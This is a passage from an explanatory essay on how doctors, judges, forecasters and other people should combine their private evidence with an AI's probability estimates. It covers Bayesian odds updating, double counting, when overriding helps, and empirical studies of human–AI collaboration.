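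Suppose the sign appears in 10% of patients with the disease and 60% of patients without it, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence than the sign that cut the AI's 90% to 47%. Suppose also that nothing in the record hints at it. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Multiplying the AI's odds of 9 to 1 by this ratio gives 1.5 to 1, so the doctor's credence should be 60%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients to whom a well-calibrated AI assigns a 90% chance of having the disease, 900 have it, and 90 of those show the sign. Of the 100 without the disease, 60 show the sign. So 90 of the 150 patients with the sign, or 60%, have the disease.

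If the doctor looks for the sign and doesn't find it, its absence is evidence for the disease. The sign is absent in 90% of patients with the disease and 40% of those without it, so not finding it multiplies the odds by 2.25, to just over 20 to 1, and raises her credence to about 95%. A doctor who lowers the AI's figure when she finds the sign, but doesn't raise it when the sign is absent, will underestimate how common the disease is. If she adjusts in both directions, her credences for the thousand patients will average exactly 90%.

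A second sign of the same strength would justify multiplying her odds by one sixth again only if the two signs occur independently both among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Her credence would then fall to 20%. If the second sign always accompanies the first, it adds no evidence, and she should stay at 60%.

### When the record hints at the sign

The figures of 10% and 60% describe patients in general, but the formula needs figures for patients whose records resemble this one. Suppose the record contains blood results that tend to go with the sign. Among patients with the same blood results, whether they show the sign will depend less on whether they have the disease. Perhaps 30% of those with the disease show it, compared with 40% of those without the disease. The ratio is then 0.75, so the odds fall only from 9 to 6.75, and the doctor's credence should be about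 87%.

The same observation can justify a drop of thirty percentage points or only three, depending on how much of its information the AI already has. A doctor who used the general figures here would count most of the sign twice, because the AI had already read blood results that carry much of the same information.

If she doesn't know how much the record revealed about the sign, she can calculate the answer at both extremes. The answer is 60% if the record gave no hint of the sign and 90% if it revealed the sign completely. The right answer usually lies between these, but it can fall outside them because a record can also make a sign stronger evidence. For example, a slight fever may mean more in a patient whose medicines suppress fever.

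A hospital that has recorded the sign in past patients can avoid this guesswork. It can look at the patients with the sign to whom the AI gave about a 90% chance of having the disease, and check what share of them had it. But it needs a fair number of these patients, because with only 20, luck could easily shift the result by ten percentage points.

### When the doctor may have misread the sign

These calculations assume that the sign is really there. Suppose instead that the doctor notices the sign in 80% of the patients who have it, and thinks she sees it in 20% of those who don't. Her evidence is then her impression of the sign, so she needs to know how often she would form that impression in each group.

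Among patients with the disease, 10% have the sign and she notices it in 80% of them, which is 8% of the group. She also imagines it in 20% of the other 90%, which is another 18%. So she reports the sign in 26% of patients with the disease. The same calculation for patients without the disease gives 48% plus 8%, or 56%. The ratio is 0.26/0.56, or about 0.46, so her credence should be about 81%.

Her unreliability removes about two thirds of the adjustment, mostly because of false alarms. The sign is rare in patients with the disease, so most of her reports of it in that group are mistakes. Even a perfect sign, present in every patient without the disease and in none with it, wouldn't help her much more. She would report it in 80% of patients without the disease and 20% of patients with it. That likelihood ratio of one quarter would still leave her estimate of the probability of disease at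 69%.

A second examination may therefore help more than further thought about what the sign means. If a colleague with the same accuracy examines the patient independently and also reports the ordinary sign, the two reports together have a ratio of one quarter (10% against 40%), and the credence falls from 81% to 69%. The colleague's report is worth less if he already knows what the doctor saw.

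### What it takes to reverse the AI's conclusion

If the AI had given the diagnosis a 99% probability, its odds would have been 99 to 1. A sign that the doctor has certainly seen and the record doesn't reveal would reduce them to 16.5 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. Private evidence strong enough to make a 90% diagnosis doubtful therefore has little effect on a 99% one.

For a yes-or-no conclusion, the evidence has to bring the odds below even. If the AI's probability is p, that happens when

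likelihood ratio < (1 − p) / p

| AI's probability | AI's odds | Ratio that brings it down to 50% | Credence after a sign with a ratio of 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2/3 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 | 1/4 | 40% |
| 90% | 9 | 1/9 | 60% |
| 99% | 99 | 1/99 | 94% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1/999 | 99.4% |

Few clinical signs have a ratio as small as 1/99. For a ratio that small, a sign found in half of the patients without a disease would have to appear in only about one in 200 of those with it. Meehl's broken leg is an exception. Only the ratio matters, and although broken legs are rare among people who stay at home, they are far rarer among people on their way to the cinema.

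The threshold for changing a treatment can be quite different from the threshold for changing a diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of having the disease. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless treatment, the doctor should treat when the odds of disease are above 1 to 4, so the sign would need a likelihood ratio below 1/36 to change her decision to treat. If treatment is worthwhile only above a 60% chance of disease, a ratio of 1/6 makes her indifferent between treating and not treating, although she still thinks the disease more likely than not.

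### Correcting the AI's figure first

The rule multiplies the starting odds, so an error in the AI's calibration carries over into the answer. Suppose the AI is overconfident, and only 80% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of disease actually have it. The true starting odds are then 4 to 1, not 9 to 1, and after the clear sign the doctor's credence should be 40%. If she trusted the AI's figure, she would reach 60% and diagnose a disease the patient probably doesn't have.

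Small errors near certainty matter more than they appear to. If the AI gives a probability of 99% when 97% would be right, the error alone would rarely affect a decision. But 99% means odds of 99 to 1, while 97% means about 32 to 1. When the doctor updates on the sign, the first probability falls to 94% and the second to 84%, so the two-point gap grows to ten. An AI that has looked reliable on ordinary patients, nearly all of whom had the disease it named, can therefore badly mislead a doctor in the few cases where she has contrary evidence.

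If a doctor knows how often the AI's diagnoses at a given confidence level turn out to be right, she can start from that frequency. If she only suspects that the AI is overconfident, she should be less certain of her answer, and she has a stronger reason to order another test.

### Why averaging is the wrong operation

Suppose three patients have equally worrying records. From the record alone, the AI gives each a 90% chance of having the disease, while the doctor, who reads records less well, would give each 75%. She finds the sign in one patient and confirms that it is absent in another, but the third goes to surgery before she can check for it. She judges the sign correctly, so her estimates are wrong only because she misjudges the record.

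| Examination | Her own estimate | Average with the AI's 90% | Correct credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 33% | 62% | 60% |
| Sign absent | 87% | 89% | 95% |
| Not done | 75% | 82.5% | 90% |

The average is nearly right for the first patient, but only by luck. For the second, no weighted average of the two estimates can be right, because the correct credence is higher than both. For the third, she has nothing to add and should adopt the AI's figure.

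Averaging her estimate with the AI's goes wrong because hers combines her reading of the record, which the AI has already done better, with the sign, which the AI lacks. The average gives some weight to her weaker reading and less than full weight to the sign.

She can separate the two by asking how much the sign changed her own mind. The sign lowered her estimate from 75% to 33%, which multiplied her odds by one sixth, from 3 to one half. Applying that factor to the AI's odds gives 60%, the correct answer, even though both of her own probabilities were wrong. This works best if she writes down her estimate before the examination, since earlier opinions are hard to reconstruct. It also assumes that she has allowed for any hint of the sign in the record. If she missed a hint that the AI picked up, her factor will be too strong.

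Averaging two estimates differs most from combining the evidence behind them when that evidence is entirely separate. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a very rare disease that neither a clinician nor an AI could diagnose alone with enough confidence to justify treatment. The AI has laboratory results and patterns from past cases, and the clinician has her bedside observations. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of patients have the disease and each body of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20. Either one alone raises the probability to about 17%, so averaging the two estimates also gives about 17%. Combining the evidence multiplies the odds by 400 and raises the probability to about 80%.

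Averaging makes sense when two judges estimate the same thing from much the same evidence and make independent errors. If two people guess the number of marbles in a jar, one will often be too high when the other is too low, and the errors will partly cancel. People may habitually average because it works well in cases like this.

### An experiment on predicting demand

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, which Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong published in *Management Science* in 2026, tests whether people combine estimates in this mistaken way. The paper's name for the habit is naïve advice-weighting. If a is the algorithm's prediction and g is the person's own, the final prediction is

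f = w × a + (1 − w) × g

where w is the weight on the algorithm. An average with a well-chosen weight for each case would do less damage, but in naïve advice-weighting w never changes.

A made-up example shows what this can cost. Suppose that each product's demand depends on a public feature, which the algorithm uses, and a private feature, which only the human forecaster can see:

demand = 131 + 1.6 × public feature + 0.75 × private feature

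Suppose a product has a public feature of 40 and a private feature of 100. The algorithm predicts 131 + 64, or 195. The private feature adds 75, so the true figure is 270. If the forecaster's first guess is 240, she can't reach 270 by averaging, because any average of 195 and 240 falls between them. An equal average gives 217.5, which is further from the truth than her first guess. To reach 270, she would have to move away from the algorithm's prediction, giving it a weight of minus two thirds.

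She might have arrived at 240 by correctly estimating that the private feature adds 75 but underestimating the rest of the demand at 165 instead of 195. For a second product with the same public feature and a private feature of zero, she would guess 165, the algorithm would correctly predict 195, and the best weight on the algorithm would be 1. No constant weight suits both products. If she instead estimates what the private feature adds and adds that to the algorithm's prediction, she adds 75 for the first product and nothing for the second, and both answers are correct.

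The person adds an adjustment to a quantity like demand, and multiplies the odds for a probability. In both cases she has to account for what the algorithm's prediction already reflects. Suppose products with a public feature of 40 usually had a private feature of about 80. An algorithm trained on past sales would have learned to predict about 255 for them without receiving the private feature, so the forecaster should add only 15.

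Participants in the first experiment behaved largely as the model of constant weighting predicts, and this caused the 20% to 61% increase in their prediction error. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which features the algorithm used, an approach called feature transparency. This helped them judge better when and how to depart from the algorithm's predictions, and their error fell by 25%. They didn't need to know how the algorithm worked beyond that.

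A third experiment tested an intervention meant to stop people from weighting the algorithm's advice at all. It steered them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and it reduced error by 34%. Because the two reductions come from separate experiments, the difference between them is only a rough guide to how much the second intervention adds, but its direction is what the arithmetic would suggest. People who know that the algorithm lacks a feature can still average their own estimate with the algorithm's, but if they ask only what that feature adds, they have no use for their own overall estimate.

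Feature transparency succeeded, but in the house-price experiment of Holstein and colleagues, notices about missing facts didn't significantly improve accuracy. Their participants had practised with feedback and already beat the model without any notice, so they may have had less to gain. The researchers also told people what the model lacked without asking them for an adjustment. Diagnosing a patient may be harder than either task, since a doctor may have a dozen impressions, some of which the AI has partly inferred.

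#### Asking for the adjustment

An organisation could also ask people directly how much the AI should adjust its answer. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares two ways to collect human judgement as an input to an algorithm. Usually, people give their own forecast. Alternatively, they can say how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that they have and it doesn't use. The paper proves, for simple models, that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because human judgement contains random error.

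Suppose a forecaster's reading of the public feature is typically off by 30 in either direction, and her reading of the private feature by 10. Her full forecast contains both errors, which together come to about 32 if they are independent. Her adjustment contains only the error of 10. A statistician could learn to correct her reading of the public feature if she always underestimated it by 30, but not if the error changes unpredictably from one product to the next.

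#### Whether people can vary the weight

People don't always use a constant weight. In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) asked 275 participants to estimate the number of objects in pictures of jars. Each participant made a first estimate, then learned an adviser's estimate and the angle from which the adviser had seen the same jar. Some angles were much better than others. For example, a view from above helps in counting upright cylinders but shows only the top disk in a stack.

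Participants gave the advice more weight when the adviser had the better view, and how the two views compared predicted that weight better than either view alone. On average, they still favoured their own estimates too much. This bias was weaker when they believed the adviser was an AI, although all the advice came from people.

The comparison was probably easier in the jar experiment because participants could see at a glance who had the better angle, whereas a demand forecaster has to work out whether her private feature matters for each product. Kumar and colleagues also measured only how far people moved towards the advice, and counted any movement away from it as zero. Their result therefore shows that people can choose sensible weights, but not that they can recognise when the right answer does not lie between the two estimates.

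### Radiologists with an AI and a patient's history

Professionals make related mistakes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023; working paper, last revised November 2025) studied how radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own knowledge. The AI lacked contextual information, in this case the patient's clinical history.

In the experiment, radiologists saw an X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both, and then stated how probable various abnormalities were. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, 227 radiologists assessed 324 chest X-rays in three versions of the experiment. In one version, 159 of them read 60 cases each, 15 under each of the four conditions, and nobody saw the same patient twice. Because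 conditions were assigned randomly, differences in results between them are unlikely to reflect easier cases or better radiologists.

The clinical history was valuable because it improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions did not improve it on average. That is surprising, since *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, notes that the AI was often more accurate than the radiologists, so those who used its predictions well should have gained from them.

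Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as statistically independent of their own information. But the AI and the radiologist had looked at the same X-ray, so when both noticed the same shadow, the radiologist counted what was largely one observation twice.

In the hospital case, the second error, counting the record twice, masks most of the effect of the sign. Suppose half of all patients with these symptoms have the disease, so the odds are even before anyone reads the record. The AI reads the record and reaches odds of 9, and the doctor reads it and reaches odds of 3. If she treats the two readings as independent, she multiplies them and gets 27, or 96%, although there is only one record and the better reading of it gives 90%. If she then finds the sign, she divides by six and gets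 82% instead of the correct 60%.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the doctor also discounts the AI, treating its evidence as having a strength of 3 instead of 9. With the sign, she now gets 3 × 3 × 1/6, or 1.5, which is correct. But if she misreads another patient's record as evidence against the disease, with odds of 1 to 3, the same procedure gives her a credence of about 14%, when 60% would still be right. The errors cancel when she and the AI agree about the record, and do the most harm when they disagree, which is when she most needs the AI. This may partly explain why an average effect close to zero can hide cases in which assistance helped and others in which it hurt.

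Distrust of machines can't fully explain the underweighting, because people underweight other people's evidence too. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), 292 adults learned about the contents of an urn from balls that they and a partner drew. They gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the balls come out. Participants had no reason to doubt what they had seen, so explaining to radiologists that an AI is reliable might not be enough to make them use it properly.

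Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can correct these errors, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The demand experiments suggest that asking for a different kind of answer can correct some of the errors, at least in a simple task, but they don't show that this would work for radiologists. The conclusion also depends on a particular model of how radiologists update their beliefs, which *Learning from an Unknown DGP* compares with two others. When that paper estimates the same model using its own belief-updating experiment, it also finds that people underweight an AI's recommendations, which supports that part of the diagnosis.

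### How overlap changes the value of advice

Amin and colleagues have worked out when double counting is bad enough to make an AI's advice harmful. They split the effect of the advice into two parts:

benefit of AI advice = value of what the AI adds − loss from combining it badly

The first part can't be negative, because someone who reasoned perfectly could always ignore advice that added nothing. But Amin and colleagues show that more information can make a person's decisions worse if she treats overlapping evidence as independent. They measure overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what she already knows.

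When a person's evidence overlaps little with the AI's, she gains from its advice even if she ignores the overlap, because there is little to count twice. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes her worse off, because it mostly repeats what she knows and she treats the repetition as confirmation. The advice helps only once the AI is accurate enough for its new information to outweigh the double counting. When overlap is high, giving her the advice is never the best option in the model. She should decide alone while the AI is weak, and the AI should decide alone once it is strong.

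A better AI doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap. If it improves by extracting more from a fixed pool of sources, such as hospital records, the share of its information that the doctor already has stays roughly the same in the model. Each new system would therefore continue to repeat much of what doctors know in fields where they work mainly from the record. If they rely instead on examining patients, the overlap would remain low, and even an imperfect system could help them.

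The model also implies that the AI alone eventually beats the assisted human at every level of overlap, if the AI keeps improving and people keep combining evidence as badly as before. Amin and colleagues take this as a reason to teach people to use AI better. The result depends on people weighing the AI's conclusion against their own overall judgement. A doctor who reported only the likelihood ratio of the sign, and left the multiplication to a computer, could not count the record twice. She could still make the AI's answer more accurate as long as she saw things it didn't, but she could also make it less accurate by overestimating how much they mattered.

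## What happens when people override AI advice

A doctor who correctly weighs evidence the AI lacks will sometimes reverse the AI's conclusion. Whether a hospital should let its doctors do so at their discretion depends on how often their reversals are right.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 100 wrong. A person reviews its answers and overrides 200 of them, including 60 of the 100 errors. The other 140 were right, so overriding them makes them wrong. The number of correct answers falls from 900 to 820 (900 + 60 − 140), even though the reviewer caught most of the AI's mistakes.

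She picks out errors better than chance, since 30% of the answers she overrides are wrong, compared with 10% of all the AI's answers. She objects to 60% of its wrong answers and about 16% of its right ones, so her objection has a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 in favour of an error. But the odds of an error were only 1 to 9 before she objected, and her objection raises them to 3 to 7. The ratio would have to be above 9 for an answer she objected to to be more likely wrong than right.

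If rejecting a correct answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, overriding AI advice helps only when more than half of the overridden answers were wrong. When a question has more than two possible answers, even that isn't enough, because the person may replace one wrong answer with another.

She could do much better by overriding the AI less often. Suppose that in 50 of the 200 cases she could name a fact the AI lacked, and that the AI was wrong in 40 of those 50. If she overrode it only in those 50 cases, she and the AI would together get 900 + 40 − 10, or 930, right. She would correct fewer of the AI's errors than before, but she would also introduce far fewer new ones.

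Unequal harms change the break-even point for overriding, as they changed the threshold for treatment. If correcting a wrong answer prevents harm G and reversing a right one causes harm B, overriding helps when the share of overridden answers that were wrong is above B / (G + B).

Suppose again that missing a disease is four times as bad as treating someone needlessly. The value of the same 200 overrides, 60 of them correct, then depends on their direction:

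| What she does | Share of overridden answers that must be wrong | Net effect of the 200 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Treats patients the AI would send home | 20% | 240 − 140 = 100 units of harm prevented |
| Sends home patients the AI would treat | 80% | 560 − 60 = 500 units of harm added |

A hospital might therefore let doctors add a treatment on a suspicion but require strong evidence before they cancel one. If a treatment is more dangerous than the disease, the hospital should reverse the rule.

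### Judges who overrule a risk score

Researchers can't tell how often real overrides are right without knowing what would have happened if people had followed the advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this for bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial, in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, so they and the algorithm are meant to assess the same risk.

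The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions and recommends detaining the riskiest defendants, about 16% of the total. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

A judge might override the algorithm only because she prefers to release more people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved if released. Nobody can observe this for the defendants who were detained, because a person in jail can't miss a court date. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within a shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. The researchers could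 therefore use the results of lenient judges, some of whom released nearly everyone, to estimate the risk among defendants whom stricter judges had detained.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, although that share has a wide margin of error. Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed a court date or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% of all defendants if every one had been released. That gap is small relative to the uncertainty in the estimate, but the rate among released defendants should have been clearly lower if the judges had detained the riskiest people.

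The results were similar when the researchers counted only new violent offences, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. This makes it less likely that the results reflect judges having other priorities, such as preventing violent crime even if it meant more missed hearings.

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. This wasn't just luck, since judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well.

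### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first weeks were spent on paid training, so how long people stayed mattered a great deal. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they liked. The test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

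The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only because they had learned something useful in interviews, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed at least as long.

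Hoffman and colleagues checked whether managers who made many exceptions had simply faced weak green applicants. They looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellows, though the second estimate is less certain. Managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work, because in the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions did not noticeably raise it.

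The evidence is weaker than in the bail study because managers weren't randomly assigned to applicants. The data also don't include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green applicant had turned the job down looks like an exception. The pattern held in months when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes that explanation less likely. The study shows that managers who made frequent exceptions did worse, but one who made two exceptions a year may have been right both times. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's impressions may be more useful in hiring for skilled jobs, and that these managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

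### Forecasts and stock

Fildes and colleagues (2009) compared supply-chain companies' computer forecasts of demand with the figures planners replaced them with. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones often didn't help or made them worse. Planners also did better when they lowered a forecast than when they raised it, probably because they were too optimistic about sales.

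The difference between large and small adjustments makes sense if planners make large ones only when they know something specific, such as that a major customer has cancelled an order. A planner who raises a forecast by 3% probably just thought it looked a little low.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, tested overrides at a car parts retailer whose merchants could change a data-driven tool's decisions. It found that overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but that merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing and worse on mature and declining ones. The likely reason is that the tool learns from past sales, and a new product has few, while a merchant may know which cars are becoming popular. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales record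 probably already contains most of what the merchant knows.

### What good overrides have in common

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar-looking defendants. Years of experience, a law degree, gender, race and political affiliation didn't predict success. The only characteristic that did was a past career in law enforcement, and judges with that background were less likely to succeed.

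The successful judges differed from the rest in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues showed this by building a model that imitated each group's release decisions using only the facts the algorithm had. The successful judges outperformed their model, so the other information must have helped them. The rest did worse than their model, so they would have made better decisions by applying their own habits consistently and ignoring everything else they had noticed.

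In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, without any detectable improvement in their results.

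*Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, calls the evidence about these judges suggestive because there were only 62 of them. The researchers could estimate the share of good judges much better than they could identify them. A hospital that wanted to give its best doctors more discretion would have the same difficulty. A doctor who was right in 12 of 20 overrides may well be good at it, but if half of the AI's answers in those cases were wrong, someone who overrode by tossing a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

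It is easier to identify the situations in which overrides help than the people who are good at overriding. Overrides worked best when the person knew something specific and relevant, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg, or when the algorithm had little data to learn from. A hospital can ask doctors to give a reason before overriding the AI, then check how often each kind of reason turns out to be right. Combining the overrides of all its doctors gives the hospital many more cases to learn from than any one doctor's record.

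### What carries over to stronger AI

The algorithms in these studies were far weaker than current AI. The bail algorithm was a points system, and the hiring test was a questionnaire. The specific failure rates of the people who overrode them are weak evidence of how well a doctor would do when overriding a system that reads a patient's whole record.

If a reviewer's judgement stays the same, her overrides do more harm as the AI improves. Suppose the AI gets only 20 of 1,000 answers wrong instead of 100, and she still objects to 60% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. She now corrects 12 errors and creates about 152, so the net loss rises from 80 correct answers to about 140.

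Better AI will also be able to use some of the information that only people could use in these studies. The bail judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report, so most of the information they had and the points system lacked was in that report, such as the description of the charges or a note that the defendant had nowhere to live. A points system couldn't use a written description, but a language model can. The good judges' advantage might shrink or disappear if they worked with a model that had the same report.

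But people may find the remaining errors easier to catch. As an AI gets better at reasoning, a growing share of its mistakes will come from missing facts. Suppose 15 of the 20 errors are of this kind, and the reviewer overrides only when she can name a fact the AI lacked. If she makes 20 overrides and 15 are right, the number of correct answers rises from 980 to 990. She should override a strong AI much less often than a weak one, but her overrides may be right more often.

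### Language models and doctors

Experiments with earlier AI gave little reason to expect that adding a person would improve on the AI alone. In a 2019 laboratory study by Green and Chen, which *Man and machine* summarises, people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted defendants' behaviour better than people who didn't, but still significantly worse than the algorithm. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found that across many tasks, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the people, and to do worse when it was the AI.

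The best-known example with doctors is Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Access didn't significantly improve their reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group. Much stronger models have since appeared. The doctors also had no bedside evidence to add, because everything they knew about a patient was in the written case. The trial therefore shows that they failed to use good advice about evidence they shared with the AI, which fits what Agarwal and colleagues found with radiologists.

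#### The Penda Health clinics

Clinicians at Penda Health, which runs a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, used a language model while seeing patients in person. Most are clinical officers, who train for three years and often work without a doctor to consult. The tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checks what the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no problem, and yellow marks a comment the clinician can choose to read. Red warns of a possible danger, and the clinician has to read the alert before continuing but still makes the decision.

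The tool receives only the clinician's notes, so anything she observes but doesn't write down is evidence the tool lacks. She also forms a view before the advice appears, because the tool responds to a diagnosis or prescription she has already entered.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The physicians judged only the notes, so the tool might look better than it was if it prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. When the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily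 be due to chance.

In a 2025 randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and compared their patients' outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) was also consistent with no effect. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. As in the earlier study, clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans.

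The trial also provides some of the most direct evidence about overriding a language model. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The panel also judged whether clinicians' responses to the advice were justified.

| What the clinician did | Alerts | Panel thought it justified |
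|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

If the panel was right, far fewer than half of the overrides were justified. But the panel judged whether decisions were reasonable, not whether they helped patients. If it relied on the written notes, an override based on a sign the clinician saw but didn't record would have looked unjustified. A clinician might also have rejected a good recommendation for a test because she knew the patient couldn't pay for it. The true share of good overrides is therefore probably higher than 8%, though such hidden reasons would have to be very common to bring it near half.

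Some overrides may have had little to do with evidence. While developing the tool, Penda tried reviewing the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and was uncomfortable taking them back. Penda moved the checks earlier, so that they run when the clinician finishes typing in a field.

The trial can't show whether clinicians should have deferred more, because it compared assisted clinicians with unassisted ones and had no group in which the AI decided alone. Such a group would be hard to create, because the AI depends on notes from someone who has examined the patient.

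It can, however, prompt her to examine the patient more thoroughly. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who, with the tool checking her work, listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri might not have listened without the tool, which couldn't hear the heart itself. This is a single case, but it shows that AI advice can prompt people to gather evidence the AI lacks, a benefit that calculations of whether to override leave out.

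### Dividing the work

If people are bad at combining their judgement with an AI's, an organisation can divide the work between them instead. In 2025 Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed separating the roles of radiologists and AI rather than having both interpret the same image. The AI could handle some cases alone while radiologists handle the rest. Or they could split the stages of a single case, with the AI assembling the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or writing the report afterwards.

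Dividing cases between radiologists and an AI works if each handles the cases they are better at. Suppose the AI alone would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, 20 of them among the 700 it is most confident about and 80 among the other 300. If radiologists take those 300 and make 60 errors, the total falls to 80. If they make 90, the total rises to 110, and the hospital would do better to leave every case to the AI.

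Private evidence makes this division risky, because an AI's confidence reflects only what it has seen. If a patient has a clear record but also a decisive sign that nobody recorded, the AI will treat her case as easy, and she will end up among the 700 that no doctor reviews. This may be rare in radiology, because most of the evidence is in the image, but it would happen more often in a clinic, where a patient may mention something important as she leaves.

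Dividing the stages avoids this problem if a person examines every patient before the AI reaches a conclusion. It also removes the temptation to average her opinion with the AI's, because she reports only what she has found. But it can fail if the handover leaves something out. A doctor whose only job is to fill in a form may not record a sign that the form has no box for, so the AI can't take it into account.

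### Whether deference erodes skill

All these arrangements rely on people who can still notice evidence the AI lacks. Doctors who regularly defer to the AI may examine patients less carefully, or get too little practice to recognise what they see.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after several clinics introduced it. Doctors found growths in a smaller share of patients afterwards, as one would expect if they had come to rely on the marks.

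However, this was an observational study that didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes over the same period, such as in the mix of patients or the doctors' workload, could explain some or all of the decline. The study also doesn't show how long such an effect would last, or whether a few weeks of practice without AI would reverse it. The skill it measured was spotting something on a screen that the AI could see too. Doctors might keep skills that the AI doesn't duplicate, such as feeling an abdomen, because they still have to use them.

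The first Penda study offers some evidence in the other direction. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues think the clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But the clinicians might instead have learned what to type to avoid alerts. To tell which, researchers would have to turn the tool off and see how well the clinicians treated patients without it.

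A modest loss of skill could make private evidence nearly worthless. In the hospital case, the doctor noticed the sign in 80% of the patients who had it and thought she saw it in 20% of those who didn't, so her report of the sign lowered the AI's estimate from 90% to 81%. If lack of practice changed those rates to 60% and 40%, her report would lower the estimate only to 88%. A hospital that tracked her overrides would then correctly conclude that she should defer more, which would give her even less practice.

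Hospitals could interrupt this cycle by having doctors examine patients and record their findings before they see the AI's answer, as Penda's clinicians do. They could also check some of those findings against a colleague's examination or a later test to see whether doctors are still good observers, even if they almost never override the AI.

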